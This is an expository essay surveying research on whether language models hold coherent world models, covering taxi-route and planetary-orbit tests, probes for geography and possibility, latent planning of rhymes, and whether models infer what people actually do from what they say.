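Researchers can test from a network's behaviour whether its local rules add up to a coherent whole. Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, begin by explaining why counting legal moves is a poor test. In a game where players drop discs into seven columns, each with room for 1,000, a program that picks columns at random, with no record of the board, will make a legal move more than 99% of the time. A network must have captured the rules if it never makes an illegal move, but it can be far from capturing them and still almost never make one.

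They propose two better tests, for worlds with a finite number of states and fixed rules for moving between them. Let L(s) be the set of all legal continuations of a sequence s. If two sequences lead to the same state, these sets must be identical:

L(s₁) = L(s₂)

The compression test checks whether the network treats two sequences alike when they lead to the same state. If two sequences lead to different states, some continuation, possibly many steps long, must be legal after one but not the other. The distinction test checks whether the network recognizes these continuations.

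Vafa and colleagues applied the tests to transformers trained on taxi journeys in Manhattan. Each journey gave a starting point, a destination and a series of directions, such as "north" or "east". The training data did not include a map of the street network, which had 4,580 intersections and 9,846 stretches of street. One transformer was trained on the shortest routes between places, one on the shortest routes after street lengths were randomly changed to imitate traffic, and one on random wanderings. All three gave valid directions for at least 96% of new journeys, and the one trained on the shortest routes found the shortest route 97% of the time.

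| Training routes | Probe finds current intersection | Same place treated alike (compression) | Differences between places recognized (distinction) | Valid routes with 10% random detours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 91% | 10% | 20% | 8% |
| Shortest, with traffic | 92% | 5% | 24% | 3% |
| Random wandering | 99% | 50% | 100% | 100% |

The probe succeeded in all three cases, so the activations contained the taxi's location. But they could contain its location without containing an accurate map of the streets. When the researchers reconstructed the streets implied by the third transformer's directions, the map had roads running in impossible directions and flyovers that don't exist. Correct directions with the same number of random errors added gave a much more accurate map, so the transformer's mistakes weren't just random errors.

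The first two transformers' low distinction scores are probably a little unfair. A good predictor of shortest routes gives almost no probability to a legal turn that leads away from the destination, and the test counts this as a failure to recognize the turn. The poor compression scores are harder to explain this way, because the shortest route onward from a corner doesn't depend on how the taxi got there. Forcing the first transformer to take a random legal turn just 1% of the time also cut its share of valid routes from 99% to 69%.

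Training models to predict further ahead has helped only a little. In *Toward Consistent World Models with Multi-Token Prediction and Latent Semantic Enhancement*, Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026) trained transformers on the shortest routes to predict up to eight turns at once. Their best version gave valid directions 99.8% of the time, but its compression score was only 14%, up from 11%.

The training data mattered much more. Vafa and colleagues ran the same two tests on two versions of Othello-GPT. The version trained on random games did well on both, while the one trained on championship games did badly. Random play reaches many strange positions that experts avoid. People also write for a purpose, so ordinary text is probably closer to the championship games, covering some parts of the world from many angles and others from only one.

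### Orbits without gravity

In the 17th century, Johannes Kepler described the planets' orbits as ellipses, which predicted their positions very well. Isaac Newton later explained the ellipses by a force between any two bodies, which depends on their masses and the distance between them:

F = G m₁m₂ / r²

Newton's law also predicts things that Kepler's ellipses can't, such as how planets would move if the Sun were heavier. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) tested whether a network that predicts orbits also learns Newton's law.

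Researchers trained a transformer on 10 million simulated sequences of planetary positions, and it predicted positions in new solar systems almost perfectly. They then trained it further to state the force on a planet, giving it only some of the true values. A network that had learned Newtonian mechanics should need few examples to fill in the rest, but this one did poorly. When the researchers searched for a formula that fitted its answers, they got a different one for each of five samples of solar systems. One was F ∝ cos(cos(2.19 m₁)), which doesn't include distance. The same search found Newton's law every time when applied to the answers of a simple method that had access to the true masses, positions and velocities.

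Part of this task is impossible from orbits alone, because a planet's mass has almost no effect on its own path. Vafa and colleagues allowed for this by providing two true force values from every solar system in the test, so the network only had to account for distance. It could have calculated distance from the coordinates it was given, so missing information doesn't explain its failure.

In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) traced part of the failure to how the network received those coordinates. Vafa and colleagues had divided each axis into 7,000 intervals and given each interval its own token. The tokens themselves don't show which intervals are neighbours, so the network had to learn this from the data. It learned this only roughly. In its representation of the tokens, a circular orbit became a blurred cloud, and without accurate positions the network couldn't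 calculate accurate distances.

Liu and colleagues gave their own transformers plain numbers instead, and added noise during training to stop small errors from building up. With the last 100 positions to look back on, a transformer represented the dimensions of the ellipse almost perfectly, but the force less well. When they let it see only the last two positions, the reverse happened. An approximation from physics shows why. For a short time step Δt, a planet's next position is

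r(t + Δt) ≈ 2r(t) − r(t − Δt) + a(t)Δt²

where a is its acceleration, or force per unit of mass. With two positions to go on, a network can't fit an ellipse and has to supply the acceleration.

Liu and colleagues present this as a network discovering Newton's forces, which seems too generous. The same equation gives the acceleration from any three successive positions by subtraction. A network that has two positions and predicts the third therefore contains the force in some form, whether or not it has anything like Newton's law. The researchers used only probes, which can detect information in the network but don't show whether the network uses it.

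The longer history led to both better predictions and Kepler's ellipses, so training on prediction would not favour a Newtonian model. An ellipse is still a coherent model of the world in the minimal sense, but it can't simulate a solar system whose Sun has changed.

Vafa and colleagues also tested three language models from 2025: o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. They gave each model a planet's coordinates at 450 moments and the force at ten of them, without saying that the numbers were forces, and asked for the remaining values. Most of the answers were poor, and the formulas that fitted them weren't Newton's law, which had surely appeared many times in all three models' training data. The experiment was small and left out an important clue, but it suggests how a model could state a law when asked and still not apply it to a planet.

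### Patchy models of the world

These results support the intermediate view that networks learn partial models of the world. Such a model can be accurate in one area and missing in another, or it can be correct about each small part even though the parts don't fit together.

Othello shows how this can happen. Two different boards sometimes allow exactly the same next moves. When Vafa and colleagues trained their Othello networks further to predict the whole board, the networks often got some discs wrong but still produced a board with the same legal moves as the real one. They had recovered as much of the board as the next move required. This partial board was still useful. After a little more training, the transformer identified the colour with more discs 96% of the time, compared with 75% for a network that hadn't been trained on Othello first.

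Mitchell, who leans towards the sceptical side of this position, concluded in 2025 that there was no strong evidence yet for abstract world models in language models. She compared Othello-GPT's rules to Ptolemy's astronomy, which predicted the planets' positions by adding more and more circles to their orbits. She thinks people probably also use a mixture of abstract models and rules of thumb, but can't store nearly as many rules. Their limited memory and energy, and a changing world, force them to find something more general. These limits constrain a large network less, so it can rely on an enormous collection of special cases until it encounters a situation that none of them covers.

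This is plausible, but networks aren't entirely free of such pressure. Beckmann and Queloz discuss "grokking", in which a network seems for a long time only to memorize its training examples, then abruptly starts getting new ones right. Its internal complexity usually falls at the same point, which suggests that it has replaced stored answers with something more compact. Beckmann and Queloz think that language models use crude and sophisticated mechanisms side by side, so it makes more sense to ask which of them handles a given task than to judge language models in general.

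Almost any result fits the patchy position, so it is informative only when someone predicts where the gaps will be. The experiments suggest two such predictions. A network should do worst where its data show the world from only one angle, as with the shortest routes. It should also ignore distinctions that rarely affect the text, as with the third version of Othello.

### Place, time and possibility in ordinary text

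All these networks, apart from the last three language models, learned from artificial sequences about a single subject. Researchers can't write down the whole world behind ordinary text, but they can check whether a model trained on it represents parts of that world, such as where places are.

In *Language Models Represent Space and Time* (2023), Gurnee and Tegmark ran place names through Meta's Llama 2 base models, which have 7 billion to 70 billion weights. They recorded the activations at the last token of each name and trained linear probes to predict latitude and longitude from them. Other probes predicted dates in the same way. The places came from three sets, covering the world, the United States and New York City (*Automatic Mapping of Anatomical Landmarks from Free-Text Using Large Language Models*, 2024). Linear probes worked about as well as nonlinear ones. Probes trained without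 a whole region still placed it in roughly the right direction, so they weren't relying only on neighbouring towns.

These probes show that the information is present in the model, but not that the model uses it. Researchers could test this by shifting a town's representation eastward and checking whether the model then puts the town in a later time zone.

The geography could also have come from simple patterns in the text. Mitchell groups these findings with much older methods that represent words by the other words that appear near them. People tend to mention neighbouring towns together, so a method that only counts which names occur near each other can recover a rough map. The result is still a map, since the towns occur together in text because they are close together in the world. But a model that learned geography this way would be on the second step of Andreas's scale, well short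 of a simulator. Mitchell places models' ability to keep track of who is doing what in a story one step higher, with the orrery.

Distinguishing what could happen from what couldn't is closer to simulating the world than to reproducing human writing. Heating soup with a hairdryer is improbable, heating it with an ice cube is impossible, and heating it with Tuesday makes no sense. People rarely write about any of these, so a model that had learned only what people usually write might treat all three as equally unlikely.

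Lepori and colleagues (2025), in *Is This Just Fantasy?*, looked for the distinctions inside language models. They calculated vectors that capture how a model's activations differ between two kinds of sentence, such as those about impossible events and those about improbable ones. These vectors sorted sentences into the right categories more reliably than the probabilities the models gave to the sentences. As with the belief states in strings of letters, this is evidence that the activations contain information missing from the output, but not that the models use it.

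*Shades of Zero* (2025) found that language models give impossible events lower probabilities than improbable ones, and nonsensical events lower probabilities still, in an analysis that accounted for how common the word sequences were. In the model whose training the study followed, the distinction between improbable and impossible events seemed to emerge later than the others. Young children also find this distinction hard. A model can therefore learn to separate these categories by predicting text, but the results don't show whether it does so by representing physical processes, such as how soup heats up, or by picking up differences in how people write about odd events and magical ones.

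Lepori and colleagues also found that the vectors reflected how people categorize the same sentences. They think the vectors could therefore help researchers form hypotheses about human thinking, such as the idea that people tell impossible events from inconceivable ones by whether they can imagine them. But this agreement is ambiguous evidence that the model represents the world. People wrote the training text, so a model that had learned only what people consider possible would also agree with them, even when they are wrong. For example, some boats can sail faster than the wind pushing them, though many people would say this is impossible. A better test would use facts like this that hardly anyone has written about, and check whether the model's activations match physics or popular opinion.

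## Whether models plan what they will write

A system that only continues familiar strings can add whatever usually comes next, without choosing a later word in advance and writing towards it. This is riskier in a rhyming couplet, where the last word must rhyme with the line before and make sense in its own line. A poet who starts the second line without an ending in mind may find that no word does both.

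A human poet's plan is also a latent state. A poet who has decided to end on "rabbit" will choose earlier words that lead up to it, so a reader who guesses the ending can predict those words better. If next-token prediction teaches a network to do the same, that gives the process view some support, though how much depends on what the network's plan contains.

### What counts as planning

Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, define latent planning as having an internal representation of a later word or idea that affects the model's writing in two ways. The representation must cause the model to write that word at some point after the next token (forward planning) and to write something beforehand that makes the word fit (backward planning). "Latent" means that the plan exists only in the activations, unlike a plan that a model writes out before answering.

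Decoding a future word from a model's activations isn't enough to show that the model planned it. If a model is printing 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on, a probe could probably predict many of the later numbers, but the model only has to add two each time. Showing that a representation causes the later word isn't enough either. When a model reads "The capital of Texas", it may already represent Austin, and erasing that representation may stop it from writing "Austin" two tokens later. But the model would have written "is" next regardless of the capital, so the representation of Austin did nothing to prepare for the word.

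The alternative to planning is improvisation, in which the model chooses the rhyme only when it reaches the end of the line. An improvising model can still rhyme well, because it can look back at the first line.

### The carrot and the rabbit

The best-known evidence of planning comes from *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025). The researchers gave Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small Anthropic model from 2024, the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and it continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) explains that they had expected the model to improvise.

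To trace how the model chose "rabbit", the researchers trained a second network to approximate the model's computations using 30 million features. A feature is a pattern of activity that tends to stand for one recognizable thing, such as a word or a sound. At the line break, before the model had written any of the second line, features for the sound of "grab it" had already activated features for "rabbit" and "habit".

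When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" features at the line break, the model ended the line with "habit" instead, and the middle of the line changed too. The "rabbit" features had been promoting comparisons, which is why the original line contained "like a". Without them, the model called the hunger "a powerful habit". The representation therefore met both of Hanna and Ameisen's conditions. The researchers also added a "green" feature from another poem at the line break, and the model wrote a line ending in "green". The same changes at other tokens had no effect.

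Lindsey and colleagues then added "rabbit" or "green" in 25 randomly chosen poems, and the model ended its line with the added word 70% of the time. After a first line about moonlight, for example, it wrote "Upon the meadow's verdant green." One of the successes they list ends in "hare", so the model may sometimes plan an idea rather than an exact word.

"On the Biology of a Large Language Model" reports features for planned words in only about half of the poems the researchers examined. The model may not always plan, or the features may have missed some of its plans. The researchers' tracing method gave them a satisfying explanation for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the paper presents the successes. Nobody outside Anthropic can repeat the experiment, because the model's weights aren't public.

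### Planning in open models

Other researchers soon ran similar tests on models with public weights. In *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models*, Nainani, Watts and colleagues (2025) gave the carrot line to Gemma-2-2B, a Google model with about 2 billion weights. The model wrote "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit." Features for "habit" mattered only when the model was about to write the word, so it had apparently improvised.

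The same model sometimes planned when it wrote code. In one task it had to sort pairs by their second item, which has index 1 in Python. Before the model wrote a comma inside the sorting command, a feature for the "1" that would come several tokens later was already active. When the researchers suppressed that feature, the model closed the bracket instead of writing the comma, and the program failed its tests. On other tasks the model improvised, and it could switch between planning and improvising within a single program. A base version of the model also planned, but less successfully than the version trained to follow instructions.

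Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026), in *What's the Plan?*, tested 23 open models with between 1 billion and 32 billion weights. To change a model's rhyme from "sick" to "pain", they averaged its activations at the end of many lines rhyming with each word and took the difference:

s = 1.5 × (average for "pain" − average for "sick")

They added this vector at the end of a new first line. One such line ended in "reddish brick". Without the vector, Gemma2 9B would have continued "And stood for years, enduring every trick". With it, the model favoured "sun and rain". In most of the models, the new rhyme appeared about as often as the models normally produced any rhyme.

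This doesn't rule out improvisation. Adding the vector to "brick" is a bit like replacing it with a word that rhymes with "pain", which would also change the rhyme chosen by a model that only looks back for one when it reaches the last word. So Maar and colleagues tested whether the second line led up to its ending. They removed the first line and the final word, leaving only "And stood for years, enduring every", and had the model supply the last word again. In all 23 models, the word fitted the original rhyme more often than chance, although the prompt no longer included a line to rhyme with. Lines written under steering led up to the new rhyme about as well as ordinary lines led up to the original one.

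Subject matter could explain some of this. First lines that end in "light" are often about the sky, and a second line about the sky may end in "night" whether or not the model planned the rhyme. Steering makes this explanation less likely because it leaves the wording of the first line unchanged, but a vector averaged over many lines that end in "light" could also represent the sky as a topic.

### An accountant

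Hanna and Ameisen studied a simpler case in five models from the Qwen-3 family, made by the Chinese company Alibaba. Given the words "Someone who handles financial records is", a model has to choose "a" or "an" before writing "accountant". If the noun comes straight after the article, the best prediction for "an" is the total probability of all the nouns that need it:

P("an" | text) = Σ P(noun | text), summed over nouns that begin with a vowel sound

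Next-token training therefore rewards a model for working out the noun early, much as it rewards working out which book reviewers were paid.

All five models were usually right when the answer was "a". When it was "an", the two smallest were always wrong, and only the largest, with 14 billion weights, was right more than 80% of the time. Failure to work out the noun doesn't fully explain the smaller models' errors. In a similar task about numbers, they could work out that one dog was left and still write "there are 1 dog".

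In the 14-billion-weight model, features for "accountant" were active before the model wrote the article and increased the probability of "an". Switching them off made the model worse at choosing "an", while multiplying their activity by five made models that had failed to choose "an" much more likely to do so. The features worked mainly by activating other features that promote one article or the other. In "is 1 dog left", the choice between "is" and "are" also depended on the number to come. Treating the phrase as a single unit could explain the result for "an accountant", but it is a less plausible explanation here.

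Hanna and Ameisen found much less planning in couplets. Near the end of the second line, the larger models use information from the end of the first line to produce the right sound. Changing the rhyme features at the end of the first line made the second line end with the new rhyme about 40% of the time, compared with a normal rhyming rate of about 60%. That is forward planning, but the change didn't make the words leading up to the new rhyme fit it any better. With the features still changed, a model was as likely to produce the new rhyme after the words of its original second line as after the words it had written under the change.

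This seems to conflict with Maar and colleagues, who found in every model that lines led up to their rhymes. The tests may explain the difference. Maar and colleagues removed the first line, so the score could rise even if the remaining words made "rain" only slightly more likely. Hanna and Ameisen kept the first line and the steering, which together may be strong enough to make a model rhyme after almost any line. A weak tendency to prepare for the rhyme would fit both results.

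Hanna and Ameisen found signs of planning over a few words. The largest model sometimes had a feature for "night" active before it wrote "in the night". When they activated such features in the middle of simple stories, the larger models sometimes adapted the phrase before the word to fit it, though this depended heavily on how strongly they activated the features.

They suggest that models learn planning late because it is demanding and training doesn't reward it much. During pre-training, a model always sees the real text up to the current token. If it wrongly predicts "a", it loses some accuracy on that token, but the text then supplies "an" and the model can still predict "accountant". A model writing by itself would be stuck with "a". Reinforcement learning, in which models continue from their own mistakes, may therefore favour planning more.

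### Where the rhyme is stored

In Claude 3.5 Haiku, only changes at the line break affected the rhyme. *Where's the Plan?* (Ma and Rui, 2026) tested whether this holds for three families of open models with up to 70 billion weights. Probes could detect the coming rhyme in the activations at the line break, more clearly in larger models.

To see whether the models used this information, Ma and Rui ran pairs of prompts that differed in one word, such as "She felt a sudden sense of fright" and the same line ending in "fear". They copied the activations at one token from the "fear" run into the "fright" run and checked whether the model's second line now rhymed with "fear". One altered line ended with "hoped that someone would appear". The table shows how often the rhyme changed when they copied the activations from all layers at once.

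| Model | Copying the last word of the first line | Copying the line break |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 76% | 1% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 90% | 0% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 85% | 67% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 75% | 2% |

Only Gemma-3-27B made much use of the line break. Copying just its most effective layer redirected 63% of the outputs (95% interval: 48% to 78%). In this model's early layers, the rhyme depends on the last word. At around layer 30, five attention heads carry information about the rhyme to the line break. The other models also had this information there but hardly used it, much as BERT had information about grammatical number that it didn't need.

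The interval is wide because Ma and Rui used only five pairs of prompts, and individual pairs ranged from 40% to 90%. Their experiment also measured the rhyme but not whether the earlier words led up to it. A model could attend to "fright" throughout the second line and still choose words that lead to "night". The near-zero results therefore show that a model can rhyme without the planning circuit in Claude 3.5 Haiku, but not that the other models failed to plan.

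Size alone doesn't explain the difference, since Llama-3.1-70B is far larger than Gemma-3-27B. Maar and colleagues also found a clear effect at the line break in Gemma2 9B, which Ma and Rui didn't test. Something about how Google designs or trains these models may matter, but nobody has identified it.

*Planning or Improvisation?* (Jacopin, 2026) reports a stricter test on Gemma 2 2B. Jacopin replaced all the model's activations at a line break with those from a nearly identical poem that called for a different rhyme. The new rhyme appeared in 11 of 1,260 lines, compared with 4 without the replacement. This difference is too small to rule out chance.

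He also added features for words such as "around" at the line break of a similar poem. The next line began with that word in 703 of 720 attempts, but its end rhyme didn't change to match. A typical result was "Around the beach he soon found out." Adding a word's feature can therefore make a model output the word immediately, without planning anything. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, the same kind of change left the start of the line sensible and put the word at the end, which is much harder to explain without a plan.

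### A stronger model and longer texts

All of these models are much weaker than the leading models of late 2026. The most capable model that researchers have tested in this way is probably Claude Opus 4.6. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (2026), Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues trained one copy of the model to describe an activation in words and another to rebuild the activation from the description. At the line break after "grab it", the description mentioned a rabbit several times.

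The researchers edited this description, changing "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese". They rebuilt the activation from each version and added the difference to the model's activation at the line break. Opus 4.6 then wrote "His hunger was like a ferocious mouse". The method worked only about half the time, and some of the other lines were odd, such as one ending "a mouse in a house of a cat".

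The descriptions can also be wrong, as Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) acknowledges. One wrongly described the prompt as containing a phrase about a white jacket. The successful edits are better evidence than the descriptions. But the researchers reused the carrot couplet more than a year after Anthropic had published it, and without any edit Opus 4.6 gave the same second line as Claude 3.5 Haiku. Opus may have memorized the line from its training data. If so, the experiment shows that the model represents the end of a memorized line before writing it, which is less impressive than planning a new one.

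Evidence of planning over longer distances is weaker. In ordinary text, Ma and Rui's probes predicted a token eight places ahead no better than guessing from token frequency alone. Ustaomeroglu, Askin and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Planning in Language Models*, found that how far ahead a model's activations carry information depends on the task, and that models also retain information about correct continuations they don't use. Their measurements are correlations, so they don't show that either kind of information affects what the models write. *How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?* (2026) reports that when models reason step by step in writing, early signs of the final answer reflect a rough guess rather than a worked-out plan.

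In *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs* (Jung, Kim and colleagues, 2026), four models with 24 to 32 billion weights wrote 500 stories each. Another model marked the main events and recorded whether each one changed a character's mind, a relationship or the outside world. Probes on the story-writing models' activations predicted the kind of event at least four events ahead better than base rates did. But beyond the next event, they had no clear advantage over predictors that had only the text of the story so far, so the probes may have picked up what any reader could have guessed.

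Jung and colleagues also pushed one of the models, OLMo, towards or away from events that change relationships. With a strong enough push, the share of such events rose or fell as intended, but the writing got somewhat worse. The same method gave no comparable control over a Gemma model, even though the events it would write next were just as easy to decode.

### Planning as a learned pattern

Models probably learned to plan rhymes from the many couplets on the web, so a defender of the reflection view could call planning just one more pattern in the corpus. But a finished couplet doesn't show that its author thought of "rabbit" before "hunger". A model that represents the ending first has learned a step in the writing that the text doesn't show. Guides to poetry advise choosing the rhyme early, but a model that could only repeat this advice wouldn't have "rabbit" active at the line break.

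A plan can still consist of recombined text. "Verdant green" and "in the night" are both stock phrases, and a model might choose an ending and then retrieve a familiar phrase that leads to it. Planning therefore counts against the idea that models only choose the next word from what came before, but it's compatible with a version of the reflection view in which they choose the ending first and then assemble familiar pieces that lead to it.

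Stock phrases can't explain everything models do to reach a target. In *A Shared Subcircuit Lets LLMs Count Down Across Tasks*, Dunefsky, Gurnee and Ameisen (2026) asked Llama-3.1-70B for sentences of a set length that ended in a given word, such as ten words ending in "telescope". The model almost always got the length right for targets of up to ten words. Three attention heads compared the current position with the target and responded more strongly as the end approached. When the researchers copied in the activations for a shorter target, the model became much more likely to write the final word early.

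The same heads were active on random strings of letters and digits. After two strings of equal length, the model predicted that a third would end at about the same point, and copying in activations from shorter strings made it predict an earlier end. No stored phrase could help with random characters, so this part of the model is closer to a general procedure than to a remembered pattern. But tracking length is only one part of planning, and the experiment doesn't show how the model made the rest of the sentence fit "telescope". Hanna and Ameisen think that planning develops piecemeal, with separate mechanisms for articles and for couplets.

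Planning a couplet doesn't require much knowledge of the world, only a good sense of which words can lead to which others. To choose "rabbit", a model needs to know that the word rhymes with "grab it" and is associated with carrots. It could know both without being able to work out what a hungry rabbit would do in a new situation. Planning a route through Manhattan, by contrast, would require an accurate map of the streets.

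Evidence of planning is also weak evidence that a model represents the writer. If a person wrote the carrot line, then "rabbit" at the line break is a forecast of what that person will write next and, in a thin sense, a guess about their intention. But the model could base that forecast entirely on how couplets usually go. Researchers could test this by telling a model beforehand that the poet is tired of rabbits and always avoids the obvious rhyme. If the model is keeping track of this particular poet, its representation of "rabbit" at the line break should be weaker.

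## Telling retrieval of stated views from inference about the people who stated them

A corpus mostly records what people have said, which isn't always what they think or do. A model asked about a group of people might repeat what they say, or it might infer what they think or do from that and everything else it has learned. The two answers can sound equally well informed, but only inference involves tracking people's latent states.

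### Nine hundred people who say they voted

Suppose that 600 of the 1,000 adults in a town voted in the last election. All 600 tell a pollster that they voted, and so do 300 of the 400 who didn't, for a total of 900. A model that retrieves what people said will answer 90% when asked what share of the adults voted, while a model that infers who actually voted will answer 60%.

They also differ about individuals. If a woman from the town says she voted, a model that retrieves stated views takes her word for it. A model that infers gives her a two-in-three chance of having voted:

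P(voted | says voted) = P(says voted | voted) × P(voted) / P(says voted) = 1 × 0.6 / 0.9 = 2/3

Her claim has raised the probability only from 60% to 67%, because most non-voters make the same claim.

In general, retrieving a stated view gives P(people say s), whereas inference gives P(people think or do z | what they say, all other evidence). Inference needs the other evidence because nothing in the 900 answers shows that a third of them are false. A model could find that evidence in ballot counts, or in how people talk about elections when no pollster is asking. If no text contained any trace of the difference between what people say and what they think or do, a model could not learn it from any amount of training, as with the paid reviewers who write exactly like sincere ones.

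Political scientists have compared survey answers with voting records for decades and written about the gap. A model could copy the share of people who actually voted, 60%, from an article about false claims of voting as easily as it could copy the share who said they voted, 90%, from a poll. Giving the correct figure therefore doesn't show that the model inferred it.

| | What people say | What people think or do |
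|---|---|---|
| Retrieved | 90%, from a published poll | 60%, from a published count |
| Inferred | The result of a poll that nobody has taken | The turnout, from a poll and other clues, when nobody has published a count |

Everything in the top row is consistent with the reflection view. A model that predicts the results of a new poll has done more than repeat its corpus, but it may have learned only how people talk. Supporting the process view requires evidence from the bottom-right cell.

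### How to test for inference

Researchers can start by asking the model about results that were unpublished when its training ended. The model can't have memorized them, though it might average similar results from its training data. If the results are survey answers, correct predictions show only that the model can predict what people say.

To test whether a model is retrieving what people said or inferring what is true of them, researchers need a case where the two differ and nobody has written that they do. Suppose a council has weighed its residents' recycling but hasn't published the weights, and the residents have reported in a survey how much they recycle. A model that predicts the weights better than the survey answers do must be correcting those answers somehow. It may have read that people exaggerate their good behavior, but that wouldn't tell it how much these residents exaggerate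 their recycling.

Another test holds the statement fixed and changes the other evidence about the person who made it. Suppose the odds are 2 to 1 that a person who claims to have voted really did. Suppose also that 90% of voters can name their polling station, but only 30% of the non-voters who claim to have voted can. If the person names the polling station, the odds that she voted rise to 6 to 1, or 86%. If she can't, they fall to 2 to 7, or 22%. A model that relies only on her statement will give the same answer in both cases. Researchers can invent the people and the details, so the answers can't be in the corpus.

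Researchers can also look for separate representations of "says" and "believes" inside the model, or of "says" and "did". They could train one probe to detect what a person claims and another to detect what the passage implies she did, using passages where the two conflict, such as one where a woman tells a pollster she voted but other details imply she didn't. If changing the "did" pattern changes the model's answer about whether she voted, but not its answer about what she told the pollster, the model represents the two separately. The studies of groups below can't show whether models do this, because they measured what models write or the probabilities they give to answers.

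### Whose answers models give

Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023), in *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*, gave nine models from OpenAI and AI21 Labs 1,498 multiple-choice questions that Pew Research had put to Americans. They compared the probability that a model gave to each answer with the share of people who had chosen it, and scored the match as

alignment = 1 − W / (N − 1)

N is the number of answers on the scale, and W is the average number of steps the model's answers would have to move along it to match the public's. If everyone chooses "a great deal" on a four-point scale, a model that always picks the next option, "a fair amount", scores 0.67, and one that always picks "not at all" scores 0.

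No model's answers matched the public's well. All 60 demographic groups in the study were closer to the public as a whole than any model was. Most models' answers were about as close to the public's as Democrats' answers on climate change are to Republicans'. The base models' answers were closest to those of moderates and people on low incomes. The answers of OpenAI's post-trained models were closer to those of liberal, educated and well-off people, which roughly fits what OpenAI had reported about the workers who rated its models' answers.

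One of those post-trained models, text-davinci-003, typically gave more than 99% of the probability to a single answer. Its answers seemed to follow the most common views among liberals and moderates, including a 99% approval rating for Joe Biden. This is like answering that all 1,000 people in the invented town say they voted. Telling models to answer as a member of a particular group made most of them match that group slightly better, but they still matched some groups better than others.

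These models, all long superseded, therefore failed even to reproduce what people tell pollsters. Matching the polls wouldn't have shown that they could infer what people think. Santurkar and colleagues acknowledge that the Pew panel has had problems with social desirability bias, the tendency to give answers that other people will approve of. A model that gave respondents' real views where these differed from their stated ones would have scored lower.

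*Mitigating Social Desirability Bias in Random Silicon Sampling* (2025) describes evidence that language models give socially approved answers in place of representative ones, and do so more when the context suggests that someone is judging them. People show the same bias when they feel judged. A model with this bias may predict survey answers better as a result, but it will be worse at estimating what the respondents think.

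### Predicting experiments before anyone publishes them

In a survey experiment, researchers show different messages to randomly chosen groups and compare the groups' average answers. The difference is the treatment effect. To predict it, a language model has to estimate how a message will change people's answers, so recalling how people usually answer isn't enough.

Stanford University (2025) reported that Luke Hewitt, Ashwini Ashokkumar and colleagues tested language models on past trials. The version since published in *Nature* covers 70 US experiments with almost 120,000 participants, according to Bickley, an academic at Queensland University of Technology. GPT-4 received descriptions of hypothetical respondents, the messages and the survey questions, and estimated how those people would respond. Its predicted effects correlated strongly with the real ones. *Evaluating the Use of Large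 Language Models as Synthetic Social Agents* (2025) reports that GPT-4 also predicted the effects in unpublished studies, and that its predictions were in many cases more reliable than those of human experts.

GPT-4 passed the first test, because it can't have retrieved results that nobody had published. It could often pick the better of two messages, but it estimated effects about twice as large as the real ones. Combining its forecasts with people's was more accurate than either alone, which suggests that the people's forecasts contained information that GPT-4's didn't.

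Bickley warns that such forecasts may reflect pattern-matching rather than insight into why people respond as they do. That may be true, but the objection would be stronger if we could use it to predict where the forecasts will fail. A more specific objection is that these were survey experiments. A model can predict that a message will lead more people to say they'll get vaccinated without predicting whether they'll actually do it.

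*Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?* (Vivalt, 2026) tested newer models on a wider range of outcomes, including some from studies of school phone bans and limits on buying sugary drinks with food benefits. Vivalt collected 36 papers whose results first appeared in 2026, gave the models only the plans researchers had registered in advance, and allowed no web access. The models answered up to 1,459 questions about effect sizes, measured in standard deviations. The table shows the average squared error on the 21 papers released from May onwards, which were new to all the models.

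| Forecast | Mean squared error |
|---|---|
| Always predict no effect | 0.040 |
| Predict the average effect in the other papers | 0.035 |
| GPT-5.1 | 0.030 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.023 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.021 |

Half of GPT-6 Astra's forecasts were within 0.053 standard deviations of the reported effect, which is less than one point on an exam where scores have a standard deviation of 15 points. The models also tended to give wider ranges for effects that turned out harder to predict. Vivalt asked them to flag any result they remembered. They flagged none from these papers, but did flag some from papers she had excluded because the findings were already public.

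This is strong evidence that models can infer results they haven't been given, but weaker evidence that they model the people in the trials. A model might make a close prediction by recalling that programmes like this one usually raise school attendance slightly and adjusting for the size of the payment, without representing any parent's reasons. In an older collection of trials, averaging the other studies of the same intervention gave a median error of 0.093, so the models probably do more than average the results they've read. But the two sets of trials differ too much for a direct comparison.

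*Predicting Field Experiments with Large Language Models* by Chen, Hu and Lu (2025) reports that a model predicted the results of 276 experiments that observed people's behaviour with 78% accuracy. The experiments came from well-known economics literature, so its training data may have included some of the results. The model had trouble with experiments about ethnicity, social norms and ethical dilemmas. People often have reasons to hide what they think about these topics, so we would expect a model that relied on stated views to struggle with them, but these experiments could also be hard to predict for other reasons.

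Enns's *Synthetic Sampling Report II* compared simulated answers with a survey of 1,500 American adults. The simulations came close on the most commonly asked poll questions but failed on most new ones, which is what we would expect from a model that retrieves published polls. The publisher, Verasight, sells surveys of real people, so it has an interest in this conclusion. The result doesn't contradict Vivalt's, because a model can overestimate both groups' answers in an experiment by ten points and still get the difference between them right.

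### More rational than people are

A classic model of rational choice says that people should pick the gamble with the highest expected value, which is the sum of each reward multiplied by its probability:

EV = Σ pᵢ rᵢ

A 50% chance of $12 has an expected value of $6, so under this rule it is better than a certain $5, though many people would take the $5.

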